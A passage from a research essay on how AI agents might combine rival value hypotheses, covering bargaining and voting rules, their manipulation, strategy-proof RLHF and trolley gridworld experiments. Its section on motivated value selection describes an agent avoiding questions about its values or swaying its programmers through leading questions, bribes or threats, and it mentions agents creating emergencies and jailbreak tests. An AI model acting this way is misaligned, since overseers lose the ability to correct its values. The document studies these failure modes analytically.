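| Apply the Nash rule to whole plans before the answer, then keep to the plan | 100–0 | 0.90 |
| Weighted sum with both causes on an equal scale | 100–0 | 0.90 |

The bargain struck in advance gives the whole budget to whichever cause the answer supports. This is better under both hypotheses than waiting for the answer and then bargaining, but the agent has to commit to it. After a "yes", hypothesis 2 still has 10% credence, so an agent that applied the Nash rule again would give 10% of the budget to that hypothesis's cause. An agent that maximizes the weighted sum needs no such commitment, because giving everything to the favoured cause still maximizes the sum after the answer.

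Bargaining again after new evidence can lead the agent away from its original plan because the Nash weights are credences divided by gains. If the agent keeps to the plan, the evidence changes the credences, but the gains remain those expected at the start. If it bargains again, it uses the gains available after the evidence, which changes the exchange rate between the hypotheses. The two procedures agree only if the ratio between the gains stays the same.

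The designer has to decide when the proportional floor should apply. Before the evidence arrives, the committed plan gives each hypothesis an expected 90% of its maximum, far more than the guaranteed half. Afterwards, it may give the less favoured hypothesis nothing. If the floor is meant to protect true values that misleading evidence has led the agent to doubt, it has to apply after the evidence arrives too. This lowers the expected share from 90% to 82%.

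This analysis assumes that value hypotheses predict what the agent will observe. A hypothesis about what users want can predict their survey answers, but a moral theory such as utilitarianism doesn't. An agent may still change its credence in such a theory after considering an argument, and Critch's result doesn't cover how a bargain should respond to that change.

### Is it worth learning about values?

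Free information never harms an ordinary expected-utility maximiser on average. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967 under several conditions, including that the agent's choice does not affect the facts it is learning about. The agent can always ignore what it learns, and it sometimes learns something that improves its choice.

Plant doubts that internal bargaining can account for the value of moral information. A philanthropist has 40% credence in a theory that favours AI safety and 60% in one that favours poverty relief, and expects that further study would leave her evenly divided. Each theory's imaginary representative is certain of that theory and cares only about its share of the resources, so neither has any interest in finding out which theory is true. The AI safety representative should support the study because its share would rise from 40% to 50%, and the poverty relief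 representative should oppose it. (Plant mistakenly reverses these positions.) Plant suggests that adding some undecided representatives might help.

The example is flawed because someone who expects to be at 50% after studying should already be at 50% now. A rational agent's credence equals the average of the credences it expects to have later. So the study must be able to either raise or lower her credence, and then the representatives' attitudes depend on whose probabilities they use.

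In the three-option example with equal credences, the Nash rule picks C without further evidence, which is worth 7 under each hypothesis. Suppose a free test points to the true hypothesis 90% of the time, so its result raises the credence in the hypothesis it favours to 0.9. If the test favours hypothesis 1, the rule gives A a two-thirds chance and C a one-third chance, which is worth 9 under hypothesis 1 and 2.3 under hypothesis 2. If it favours hypothesis 2, these values are reversed.

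A representative who uses its own hypothesis's predictions expects a favourable result with probability 0.9, so it values the test at 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2.3, or about 8.3, and both representatives want the test. If they use the agent's overall probability of one half instead, each values the test at only about 5.7, and both would refuse it and even give up something to avoid it. The first method seems right, because a hypothesis's utilities matter only if it is true, so its representative should consider what the test would show in that case. Critch's first requirement also implies this method. An engineer who computed each hypothesis's expected gain from the agent's overall forecast could build an agent that avoids learning about its own values.

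London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, study a different kind of learning, in which an agent describes its options in finer detail. For example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and see only a choice between sharing it and fighting over it. On reflection, the arborist realises that she wants the seeds and the baker that he wants the rind, so each can have everything they value. London and Mohseni prove that, for a single agent, splitting its best option into two finer ones raises the expected utility of its best choice. They assume that the agent's current valuation equals the average of the valuations it might reach on reflection, and that it thinks the two finer options might differ in value. The agent gains because it can then take the better part of what used to be a bundle.

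They also show that this can resolve a conflict between two values without an exchange rate between them, if it reveals an option that is better on both values. An agent with rival hypotheses could use this before applying any rule. When A and B are opposed, it may find a version of A that loses little under hypothesis 2. Such a version may not exist, but the probability that it does is positive if the agent's uncertainty allows for one.

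For Nash bargaining, London and Mohseni consider two parties who divide a resource and then discover that it has two parts, which they may value differently. They conclude that the discovery raises both parties' expected gains. In the extreme case, where each party wants a different part, each gets all of what it values instead of half.

A party's Nash payoff can fall when more agreements become available, even if the disagreement point stays fixed. Adding an option worth 10 and 6.5 to the three-option example reduced the gain under hypothesis 2 from 7 to 6.5. Their explanation, that the payoff never falls, is therefore wrong in general, but their conclusion does hold when the two parts are equally valuable and neither party is more likely than the other to have any particular pattern of preferences. The largest product of gains can't fall when the menu grows, and if two numbers have at least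 as large a product as two equal numbers, their average is at least as large too. Since the parties' prospects are symmetric, each can expect that average. An agent's two value hypotheses will seldom be this symmetric, so describing the options more finely may still reduce the gain under one of them.

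## How can these rules be manipulated, and by whom?

Voters sometimes gain by lying about their preferences. MacAskill and colleagues dismiss this worry for moral uncertainty. They see no sense in which a theory could lie, since a decision-maker knows which theories she finds plausible and how each one ranks the options. Newberry and Ord accept that most voting systems reward misrepresentation, but they think the designer of an imaginary parliament can rule it out by stipulation.

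This is a reasonable answer for a person reflecting alone, but an AI agent gets its hypotheses, credences and options from outside. People who report their values may exaggerate, and companies that supply training data can make some hypotheses look more probable than they are. A user or another program may set the list of options. The agent may choose whom to ask about its values, and when. These parties control different inputs, so a rule that resists manipulation by one may be vulnerable to another.

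### Adding options to the menu

Borda scoring is the easiest rule to manipulate by changing the list of options. In the three-option example, it picks A. Suppose someone adds an option that both hypotheses rank just below C. Nobody would choose it, since C is better under both hypotheses, but it gives C an extra point under each. Someone who prefers B can do the same by adding two options just below B.

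| Menu | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | A |
| A, B, C and one option just below C | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.0 | C |
| A, B, C and two options just below B | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | B |

Nehring states the general result that enough well-chosen dominated options can make any undominated option the Borda winner. If the rankings have no ties and someone adds n inferior copies of an option X just below X in every ranking, X gains n points under every hypothesis. A rival gains n points under the hypotheses that rank it above X and loses n points under the others. Unless some rival is above X under every hypothesis, X must overtake them all as n grows. If the original menu has only two options, the one that is better only under a hypothesis with 1% credence needs 99 inferior copies to win. A program that generates options could produce those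 in seconds.

The other side can also add copies. If it adds m inferior copies of A to the three-option example, B needs more than 1.5m + 1 copies to win, so the outcome depends partly on who can add more options.

Splitting one option into two equivalent ones can change which option Borda scoring picks, even if nobody intends to manipulate the result. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who sees a runaway train heading for five people. She can do nothing, flick a switch that diverts the train towards one person, or push a large man in front of it. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks the switch first, pushing second and doing nothing last. She has 30% credence in each of two versions of Kantianism. Both rank doing nothing first, but one ranks the switch above pushing while the other ranks them equally. Borda scoring picks the switch over doing nothing, by 0.5 to 0.4.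 If Sophie then notices that she can flick the switch left or right, with identical results, doing nothing wins by 0.6 to 0.5.

MacAskill and colleagues propose giving each option a size and dividing that size among its copies. This solves Sophie's problem because her two ways of flicking the switch are exactly tied. It works less well when one copy is slightly worse. In the three-option example, let A, B and C each have size 1/3, and let an inferior copy take half of C's size. C then scores 1/6 and A scores 2/15, so C still wins. C wins whenever the copy takes more than two fifths of its size. B can still win as well, but it needs five equal-sized inferior copies instead of two.

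The repair limits how far the manipulation can go. If two options each start with size 1/2, no number of inferior copies can make an option win when it is better only under hypotheses with total credence of 25% or less. But this assumes somebody recognises the copies as copies and divides the size among them. Whoever assigns the sizes can also manipulate the result.

MacAskill and colleagues discuss a more drastic change, scoring each option against every conceivable option instead of only the available ones. Nobody could then change the scores by adding options. They tentatively reject this because a decision-maker would have no idea what proportion of all conceivable options are worse than the one she is considering.

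### Moving the disagreement point

Under Nash bargaining, adding an option can affect the choice by changing the point from which the agent measures gains. Abdullah's four grant proposals illustrate this. He has equal credence in both hypotheses, so multiplying each proposal's two gains ranks the proposals correctly without exponents. In the table, gains are measured from the worst proposal on the menu under each hypothesis. The first gain listed is the one if all sentient animals matter.

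| Proposal | Gains without the rat experiments | Product | Gains with the rat experiments | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 0 and 10 | 0 | 60 and 10 | 600 |
| Vegan leaflets | 10 and 0 | 0 | 70 and 0 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 5 and 9 | 45 | 65 and 9 | 585 |

A supporter of cash transfers could therefore win by submitting a bad enough proposal, even though it has no chance of being funded. If lotteries are available, the choice starts to shift toward cash transfers when the new proposal's value under the all-animals hypothesis falls below −30, and cash transfers win outright at −40.

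Measuring gains from the worst undominated proposal prevents this. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that methods that rescale each hypothesis by the spread of its utilities have the same weakness and the same remedy. Range normalisation, for example, also switches from eradication to cash transfers when the rat experiments are among the options. With the hypotheses weighted equally, cash transfers then score 1.86 and eradication 1.83.

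This remedy works only against dominated options, and it is easy to make a terrible option undominated by making it slightly better than every other option under one hypothesis. Suppose someone who wants A adds option H to the three-option example, worth 10.1 under hypothesis 1 and −20 under hypothesis 2. H is now the worst undominated option under hypothesis 2, so the gains under that hypothesis rise from 0 to 20 for A, from 10 to 30 for B and from 7 to 27 for C, and C's relative advantage over A shrinks. The Nash product is now 13.2 for A and 12.0 for C, and no lottery does better than A. The agent therefore switches from C to A, without ever choosing H.

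Measuring gains from the random dictator lottery doesn't help. H becomes the favourite under hypothesis 1, which makes the lottery much worse under hypothesis 2, and the Nash rule again picks A for certain. Using the random dictator as the actual decision rule is even worse, because the agent then picks H with probability 0.6.

A fixed default, such as doing nothing, doesn't depend on the menu, but it gives power to anyone who can change what happens when the agent does nothing. As an earlier example showed, a default that is disastrous under one hypothesis can let a rival hypothesis with 1% credence determine the decision. It would be safer to set each hypothesis's zero point in advance, using a list of options that nobody can extend later, though the designer would then have to protect that list.

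### Lying about a ranking

Suppose two groups of people supply the two hypotheses in the three-option example, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and each group knows the other's preferences. Group 1's true ranking, from best to worst, is A, C, B, and group 2's is B, C, A. The table shows the Borda winner for two possible reports from each group.

| | Group 2 reports B, C, A (honest) | Group 2 reports C, B, A |
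|---|---|---|
| **Group 1 reports A, C, B (honest)** | A | C |
| **Group 1 reports A, B, C** | B | A |

If both groups report honestly, A wins, which is the worst result for group 2. Group 2 can get C instead by pretending to prefer C to B. Group 1 can stop this by pretending that C is its last choice. But if group 2 then reports honestly again, B wins, which is the worst result for group 1. In every cell of the table, one group would gain by changing its report.

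Rules other than Borda scoring can also be manipulated. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved what is now called the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem: when at least three options can win and the rule involves no chance, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, which always follow the same person's ranking. The favourite-theory rule is strategy-proof as long as the credences stay fixed, because it is a dictatorship of the most probable hypothesis.

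Allowing lotteries makes more strategy-proof rules possible. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that every strategy-proof scheme of this kind is a lottery over two simpler types of scheme: those in which only one person can affect the outcome, and those in which the outcome always comes from a fixed pair of options. The random dictator is a lottery over schemes of the first type. If group 2 reports C as its favourite under this rule, it replaces a 40% chance of B with a 40% chance of C, so its expected utility falls from 4 to 2.8.

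An agent could also draw two options at random and pick the one that more of its credence favours. Lying can't help under this rule either, since the only possible lie is to vote for the worse of the two options. In the three-option example, this gives A a 2/3 chance and C a 1/3 chance. But the draw can produce two bad options. If the menu also includes an inferior copy of C, the agent has a 1/6 chance of choosing the copy. Gibbard's result implies that the random dictator is the only strategy-proof rule that never picks a dominated option. Under the random dictator, however, the agent never chooses C, even if C is almost ideal under both hypotheses.

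The result also assumes that nobody ranks two options equally. In *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015) prove that no extension of the random dictator to rankings with ties is both strategy-proof and efficient, even under a much weaker standard of strategy-proofness. A rule is efficient if it never uses a Pareto-dominated lottery. This matters because many value hypotheses will rank some options equally, as common-sense morality did with a donation and a car.

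A rule that resists menu manipulation can still reward lying. Nehring's alternative to Borda scoring weights an option's margin over each rival by the credence that the rival is best, so margins over dominated options don't count. Suppose people with 52% of the weight rank P above Q above R, and the other 48% rank Q above R above P. If everyone is honest, Q dominates R, so only the contest between P and Q counts, and P wins. But if people with 30% of the weight, all from the second group, falsely rank R first and Q second, R is no longer dominated and margins over it count. Q beats R easily and P barely does, so Q, the liars' true favourite, wins. Nehring proves that any rule of this type violates monotonicity (raising an option in someone's ranking can make it lose) if it ignores dominated options, gives some weight to every option that is somebody's favourite, and adjusts its weights smoothly.

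### Lying about utilities

If an agent adds up reported utilities, a group can gain influence simply by exaggerating. Group 2, for example, can make B win by multiplying all its numbers by 100. This has no effect under scale-free rules, but a group can still misreport where an option falls between its best and its worst.

The next table shows how group 1 can exploit Nash bargaining by understating the value of C, which is really worth 7 to both groups. Group 2 reports its values honestly throughout, and gains are measured from the worst option on the menu.

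| Group 1's claimed value for C | Nash choice | True value to group 1 | True value to group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (honest) | C | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 20% A, 80% C | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| 3.1 | 42% A, 58% C | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| 2.9 | 60% A, 40% B | 6 | 4 |

Group 1 gains by understating the value of the compromise, C, because the rule then gives it a larger chance of A. If it understates C too much, C appears worse than a lottery between A and B, so the rule no longer chooses C and group 1 does worse than if it had been honest. C can also be lost when both groups moderately understate its value. If group 1 says C is worth 5 and group 2 says it is worth 4.9, the rule picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The groups get expected values of 6 and 4, although C would have given them 7 each.

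Group 2 never falls below 4 in the table because each hypothesis gets at least its credence times its largest gain. The proof uses only that hypothesis's own utilities, so this minimum holds whatever anyone else reports. A group that lies can take an honest group's share of a compromise, but it can't push that group below the minimum. Range normalisation doesn't guarantee such a minimum. If group 1 claims that C is worth 5, the totals are 0.60 for A and 0.58 for C, so the agent picks A and group 2 gets nothing.

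Economists have studied this kind of lying mostly in the division of goods. In 1979, Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian analyzed two people who divide a single good under Nash's rule and may claim any utility function that isn't risk-loving. They showed that, whatever the other person claims, each does best by claiming that value is proportional to quantity, which is the least risk-averse claim the rules allow. Both therefore make this claim and split the good equally.

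The banker's budget shows why. Suppose the health hypothesis values a donation according to its size raised to the power a, and the climate hypothesis uses the power b. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, health charities get a share of

0.6a / (0.6a + 0.4b)

which rises with a for every value of b. Someone who speaks for the health hypothesis, and truly thinks value rises with the square root of the donation (a = 0.5), gets 43% of the budget by being honest and 60% by claiming that value is proportional to money (a = 1). Claiming a power above 1 would backfire if the agent can use lotteries. The agent would then prefer a 60% chance of the whole budget to a certain 60% of it, and someone with the square-root view values that gamble less.

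If both sides exaggerate as much as they can, the budget is split in proportion to credence, whatever their true attitudes to risk. Lloyd argued for this same split on grounds of fairness. A designer who expects strategic reports could therefore divide the money by credence from the start and remove the incentive to lie.

With several goods, the parties may also care about different things, so a proportional split of each good can be wasteful. Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) considers two people who divide any number of goods and may report any increasing utility function that isn't risk-loving. In one equilibrium, they get what a market would give them if they started with equal incomes and traded according to their true preferences. This holds for a class of rules that includes Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky. Strategic lying therefore doesn't always destroy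 the gains from trade, although Sobel's result concerns two equal parties and divisible goods, not a menu like A, B and C.

### Strategic feedback in AI training

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people called labellers compare pairs of outputs and the model learns to produce what they prefer. Labellers may disagree, and some may want to push the model towards their own views. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse this as a problem of strategic reporting in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They cite Siththaranjan and colleagues' finding that standard training of this kind implicitly combines preferences by Borda count, which gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences.

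In this model, each output has known features, and each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of those features. A strategic labeller answers every comparison as if their weights were different. The aim is to maximise the average reward across labellers, so the model assumes a common scale.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategy-proof. With one of them, a single strategic labeller can make the trained system almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, a labeller who strongly disagrees with everyone else claims to care a great deal about a feature that actually matters to nobody. The false claim gives this labeller enough influence to pull the system away from what the others want. This form of the inflated-stakes problem would be hard to notice because the other labellers are indifferent to the feature.

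They also prove that, with k labellers, any strategy-proof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average reward, however much data it has. To prove this, they treat the training method as a voting rule and apply the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. A rule that always follows one labeller does badly when all the others want the opposite, and a rule that only chooses between two fixed outputs does badly when both are worthless.

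Their own method avoids this limit by also assuming that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. It estimates every labeller's weights, takes the median for each feature, and allows for estimation error by choosing the policy with the best worst case. A median is hard to move by exaggerating. If five labellers weight a feature at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, the median is 3, and it stays at 3 if the last one claims 900 instead, while the average jumps from 3.8 to 182.

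The method is only approximately strategy-proof, but the amount a labeller can gain by lying shrinks as each labeller supplies more comparisons. The result approaches the best average reward as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. Adding labellers alone is not enough, because part of the error bound grows with the number of labellers unless each one also supplies more comparisons.

This method would be much less useful to an agent with a few hypotheses of unequal credence. If the agent weighted the median by credence, a hypothesis with credence 0.6 would determine the weight on every feature, and the others would have no influence. The median resists misreporting because it ignores how far the minority's preferred weights are from the median, but a compromise needs to take that distance into account.

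### Changing the credences

Someone who supplies training data can change the credences without changing the utilities. The simplest method is to add copies of a favoured hypothesis. If the copies divide the original credence, they have no effect on the Nash product, Borda scoring or the random dictator, but they can change the favourite-theory rule's choice. If a careless designer instead gives every listed hypothesis the same credence, two hypotheses would start at 50% each, and adding two copies of hypothesis 1 would raise its total to 75%. The random dictator's chance of picking A would rise from 50% to 75%, and the Nash rule would switch from C to a lottery with a one-sixth chance of A. No rule in this family can correct for inflated credences, because each takes the credences as given.

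Suppose someone adds an extreme hypothesis to the three-option example. It has 1% credence, and under it B is worth 1,000 and A and C are worth nothing. The other two credences shrink in proportion. The weighted sum switches from C to B, which scores 14.0 to C's 6.9. Under Nash bargaining, the agent picks C about 98% of the time and B about 2%, and this would be the same if B were worth a billion under the new hypothesis. The random dictator's chance of picking B rises from 40% to 40.6%. Borda scoring still picks A.

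Without lotteries, Nash bargaining is much easier to manipulate. A new hypothesis that ranks C last, however small its credence, reduces C's product to zero. Suppose the menu also includes a poor option worth 1 under each of the original hypotheses and slightly better than C under the new one. A and B already have products of zero, so the agent would choose the poor option. A saboteur could therefore veto any compromise by adding one hypothesis with a credence of one in a million. A designer whose agent cannot randomise would have to ignore hypotheses below some minimum credence, which would bring back the problem of split hypotheses.

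### An agent that steers its own learning

The agent may also have a reason to influence what it learns about its values. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this motivated value selection. An agent that learns by asking questions could choose people likely to give a particular answer, ask them when they are tired, or use leading questions. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten them.

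Armstrong describes an agent that gives equal probability to two hypotheses, one that values baking cakes and one that values killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which hypothesis is right. The hypotheses share a utility scale on which one cake and one death count equally. If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

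A badly designed agent evaluates asking by its current credences. It expects to hear "cake" or "death" with equal probability and to act accordingly, but it still gives each hypothesis half the weight when it judges the results. One cake is then worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average. The agent doesn't ask, because causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5. Judging each outcome by the credences the agent would have after hearing the answer fixes this. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the agent asks. An agent that uses Nash bargaining can make the same mistake if it calculates each hypothesis's prospects from the agent's overall forecast, as in the earlier example of a free test that both representatives would refuse.

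A subtler problem remains if the agent can already predict that the programmers will say "cake", but its credences will stay at 50–50 until it hears them say so. Asking would lead to one cake, worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5. The agent avoids the question because the answer would commit it to the value that is harder to satisfy. If it could bake three cakes but cause only one death, it would want to ask, and would even give up some utility to do so.

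Armstrong argues that an agent with rival value hypotheses must satisfy "conservation of expected ethics", the condition that no action may change the expected value of its credence in any hypothesis. An agent that can predict an answer about its values must therefore already have updated on it. Rational credences about facts meet this condition automatically, but a designer who writes a separate procedure for updating values could easily violate it.

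The condition must also hold given any particular fact, such as "baking cakes is easy". Suppose the agent knows that it can do the easy task three times and the hard one only once, but doesn't yet know which task is which. If it expects to hear that the hard task is the right one, listening lowers its expected utility from 1.5 to 1, even though its overall credences stay at 50–50. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build an agent that satisfies this stronger condition, and that the condition may be too strong.

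A scale-free rule changes the direction of the incentive to manipulate but doesn't remove it. A Nash agent that violates the condition and can predict the answer "cake" would refuse to ask. If it doesn't ask, it bakes a cake or causes three deaths with equal probability, so the cake and death hypotheses gain 0.5 and 1.5, and the product is 0.75. If it asks, they gain 1 and 0, and the product is zero. It would also refuse to ask if the predicted answer were "death". The Nash agent therefore tries to stay uncertain, while the expected-utility agent steers towards whichever value is easier to satisfy. An agent using the favourite-theory rule would block any predictable change that would remove the leading hypothesis from first place.

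Armstrong also describes an agent that doesn't care whether its values change. When it switches from one utility function to another, the designer adds a constant that exactly compensates for the difference in expected utility. The agent pursues its current values until the switch and its new values afterwards, and it gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch. But it will sacrifice anything it may value later for the smallest gain now, and it has no reason to protect the mechanism that updates its values. The compensation is defined for such a switch, so it would need adapting for an agent that bargains between several hypotheses at once.

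### How the rules compare

The table compares five rules with expected utility at a fixed exchange rate. It assumes that a split hypothesis divides its credence among its copies, and that Nash bargaining and range normalisation look for the worst outcome only among undominated options. It leaves out inflated credences and steered learning because none of these rules prevents either.

| Rule | Adding options | Lying about values | Splitting a hypothesis | Adding an improbable hypothesis with huge utilities |
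|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | No effect unless the new option wins | Inflating the stakes pays | No effect | Can decide the outcome |
| Range normalisation | An undominated option can change the choice | Understating a compromise can pay, and others may get nothing | No effect | Influence limited by credence |
| Nash bargaining with lotteries | An undominated option can change the choice | Understating a compromise can pay, but others keep their floor | No effect | Influence limited by credence, unless the fallback is terrible under its rivals |
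| Borda scoring | Dominated options can make any undominated option win | Misplacing a rival can pay | No effect | Influence limited by credence |
| Random dictator | Only a new favourite has an effect | Never pays if there are no ties | No effect | Gets a chance equal to its credence |
| Favourite theory | Only a new favourite of the leading hypothesis has an effect | Never pays | Can change the choice | No effect |

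## What has been found when such rules were built into AI systems?

Most of the evidence so far consists of proofs and worked examples, but a few researchers have built such rules into AI systems. The systems that weigh rival ethical theories are mostly small. Voting theory also applies to language models trained on human feedback, which are much larger, but these combine people's judgements rather than value hypotheses.

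### Ethical theories as voters in a gridworld

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained small agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to high reward. Each agent moved on a grid where a runaway trolley was heading for between 1 and 10 people. The agent could stand on a switch to divert the trolley towards somebody else, and in some versions it could push a large man onto the track. It divided its credence between utilitarianism, which counts everyone harmed, and deontology, which counts only the harm the agent causes.

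Their first method is called Nash voting. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy, and not to Nash bargaining. The method works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, every theory receives the same voting budget.
2. At each time step, every theory casts votes of any size for or against each available action.
3. The agent multiplies the votes by the credences, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total.
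4. Each theory pays for its votes out of its budget. Once it has spent everything, it has no further say until the episode ends.

Each theory has its own neural network, which votes on its behalf and learns, by competing with the other network, to get as much value as possible for that theory. The system doesn't use a disagreement point or a product of gains.

Ecoffet and Lehman scale each hypothesis's votes by its credence, rather than scaling its budget, so that a hypothesis doesn't gain influence by being split into versions. Suppose instead that budgets equalled credences and that a vote of size v used v² of the budget. Deontology, with credence 0.4, could cast 0.63 votes, and utilitarianism, with credence 0.6, would win with 0.77. But if deontology were split into two versions with credence 0.2 each, they would cast 0.89 votes between them and win.

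The second method adapts variance voting to a sequence of decisions and does not allow strategic voting. The agent estimates how much value each action would lead to under each theory, then rescales each theory's estimates by their typical spread before summing across theories. The typical spread comes from averaging the variance over all the situations the agent encounters.

The table gives the utilities in three of the dilemmas.

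| Dilemma | Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Divert the trolley towards one person | −1 | −1 |
| | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Double | Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| | Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Divert the trolley towards one person | −1 | −1 |
| | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| | Trigger a disaster | −300 | −10 |

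In the classic dilemma, the number of people on the track did not affect the outcome under Nash voting. Both networks spent their whole voting budget on their favourite action, so the theory with more credence always won. When an episode contained two dilemmas in a row, the networks learned to save votes if little was at stake in the first, and the agent became partly sensitive to the number of people.

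Variance voting responded to X even in a single dilemma, because the typical spread is calculated over many episodes. If we treat each episode as one choice between two actions, the difference between them is always 1 under deontology and X − 1 under utilitarianism. When X ranges evenly from 1 to 10, the utilitarian difference has a typical (root-mean-square) size of 5.2, so an agent with equal credences diverts the trolley when X is above 6.2. If training had included up to 100 people, the threshold would be about 58. The exchange rate between the theories therefore depends on the training situations, and whoever chooses them influences the agent's decisions.

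The compromise in the double dilemma is to divert the trolley. Nash voting never chose it, apart from minor artefacts. Variance voting chose it when the credences were fairly close, and more often as X rose. Nash bargaining, unlike Nash voting, would also choose it. With X at 10 and gains measured from the worst outcome, it would divert the trolley with certainty at any credence in utilitarianism between 25% and 89%.

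Ecoffet and Lehman attribute the failure partly to the networks' ability to predict their opponents, which removes the incentive to support a second-best action. When they trained the networks without a fixed opponent, Nash voting sometimes produced the compromise.

In the doomsday dilemma, the disaster is the worst action under both theories, and neither method chose it. Adding it had no effect on Nash voting but often made variance voting switch from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. In the simplified version with one choice per episode and X at 10, the credence in utilitarianism needed for variance voting to divert the trolley rises from 37% to 78%. The disaster widens the range of utilitarian values far more than the range of deontological ones, so the difference between 1 and 10 people becomes tiny by comparison. Deleting dominated actions would solve this case, but Ecoffet and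 Lehman point out that the problem returns if a third theory with a tiny credence favours the disaster.

### Sequences of actions

A fourth dilemma exposed an error that can affect any rule that combines hypotheses one step at a time. In this dilemma, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the large man. Lying without then pushing is dominated, because it breaks a deontological rule and saves nobody. Agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method, often lied and then didn't push. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the best action will follow, and here each theory's estimate assumed that the action it ranked highest would follow. Utilitarianism therefore voted for the lie as a step towards the push, but the push was then outvoted. The error almost disappeared when the estimates used the action the agent would actually take next.

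Ecoffet and Lehman considered lotteries but rejected them. Suppose pressing a button is right according to a theory with 0.1% credence and catastrophic according to every other theory. An agent that applies the random dictator rule at every step has a 63% chance of pressing the button within 1,000 steps. Nash bargaining is no safer if nothing else matters under the improbable theory, since the proportional floor then requires at least a 0.1% chance of pressing the button at each step. The agent could draw once for its whole policy, but many teams may deploy many agents, each with its own draw, so the risk would still accumulate.

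These experiments are weak evidence about which method would work better in practice. Each plot comes from one training run, and when training didn't settle, Ecoffet and Lehman chose the plot they thought was closest to the equilibrium. Nash voting was often unstable, and with two double dilemmas in a row it never settled. Variance voting was steadier, but they constructed a case where it can't settle. In that case, each choice changes the situations the agent meets, which changes the theories' spreads in a way that favours the opposite choice.

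They also raise a worry about Nash voting that they did not test. A network might learn to steer the agent into situations where the other theory has a great deal at stake, so that the other theory's network uses up its budget. In a capable agent, this would be an incentive to create emergencies. Nash bargaining doesn't create this incentive, because a single agent maximises the product and no part of it acts for only one hypothesis.

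### Reward learning as Borda scoring

Developers of language models have used something close to a voting rule on a far larger scale, mostly without intending to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from labellers' comparisons to give each answer a score. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the probability of a labeller preferring one answer to another is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference between the answers' scores. It treats all the labellers as one person who sometimes makes mistakes.

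Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what the reward model learns if the labellers really disagree and the data don't record who made each comparison. They proved that it ranks answers by Borda count, meaning the average probability that an answer wins against the others. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof and trace its key equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, raising or lowering any one of them slightly brings no improvement. For each answer, this requires the average win rate that the model predicts to equal the average win rate in the data, which is the Borda count. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so a higher Borda count always means a higher score. (The proof assumes unlimited data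 and a model that can give each answer any score.)

Suppose that 60% of labellers have the utilities of hypothesis 1 in the three-option example, 40% have those of hypothesis 2, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer. The average win rates are then 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, and the learned scores are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27 respectively. The scores would be the same if C were worth 9.9 to everybody.

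Further training then shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers. In the standard formula, each answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability times the exponential of its score multiplied by a constant. If the three answers start out equally likely, a constant of 1 gives A a probability of 43%, but a constant of 10 gives it 93%. Under strong optimisation, a small difference in score can therefore make the model choose A almost every time, even though 40% of labellers rank it last.

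Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones. In this example it does the opposite, because the result depends on which other answers are in the pool. Adding a slightly worse version of C would make C win, as in the earlier example of menu manipulation. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer without anyone intending it, so the number of versions in the sample can affect which values the model learns.

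Some developers first replace the labellers' votes on each pair with the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the method into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many other answers they beat by majority vote. This step also discards the size of each majority.

### Two objectives in one reward model

One of Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiments is close to a case of rival value hypotheses, because the disagreement was between two objectives. They used a public dataset in which labellers chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer.

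| Reward model | Jailbreaks for which it prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, scored by the lowest percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

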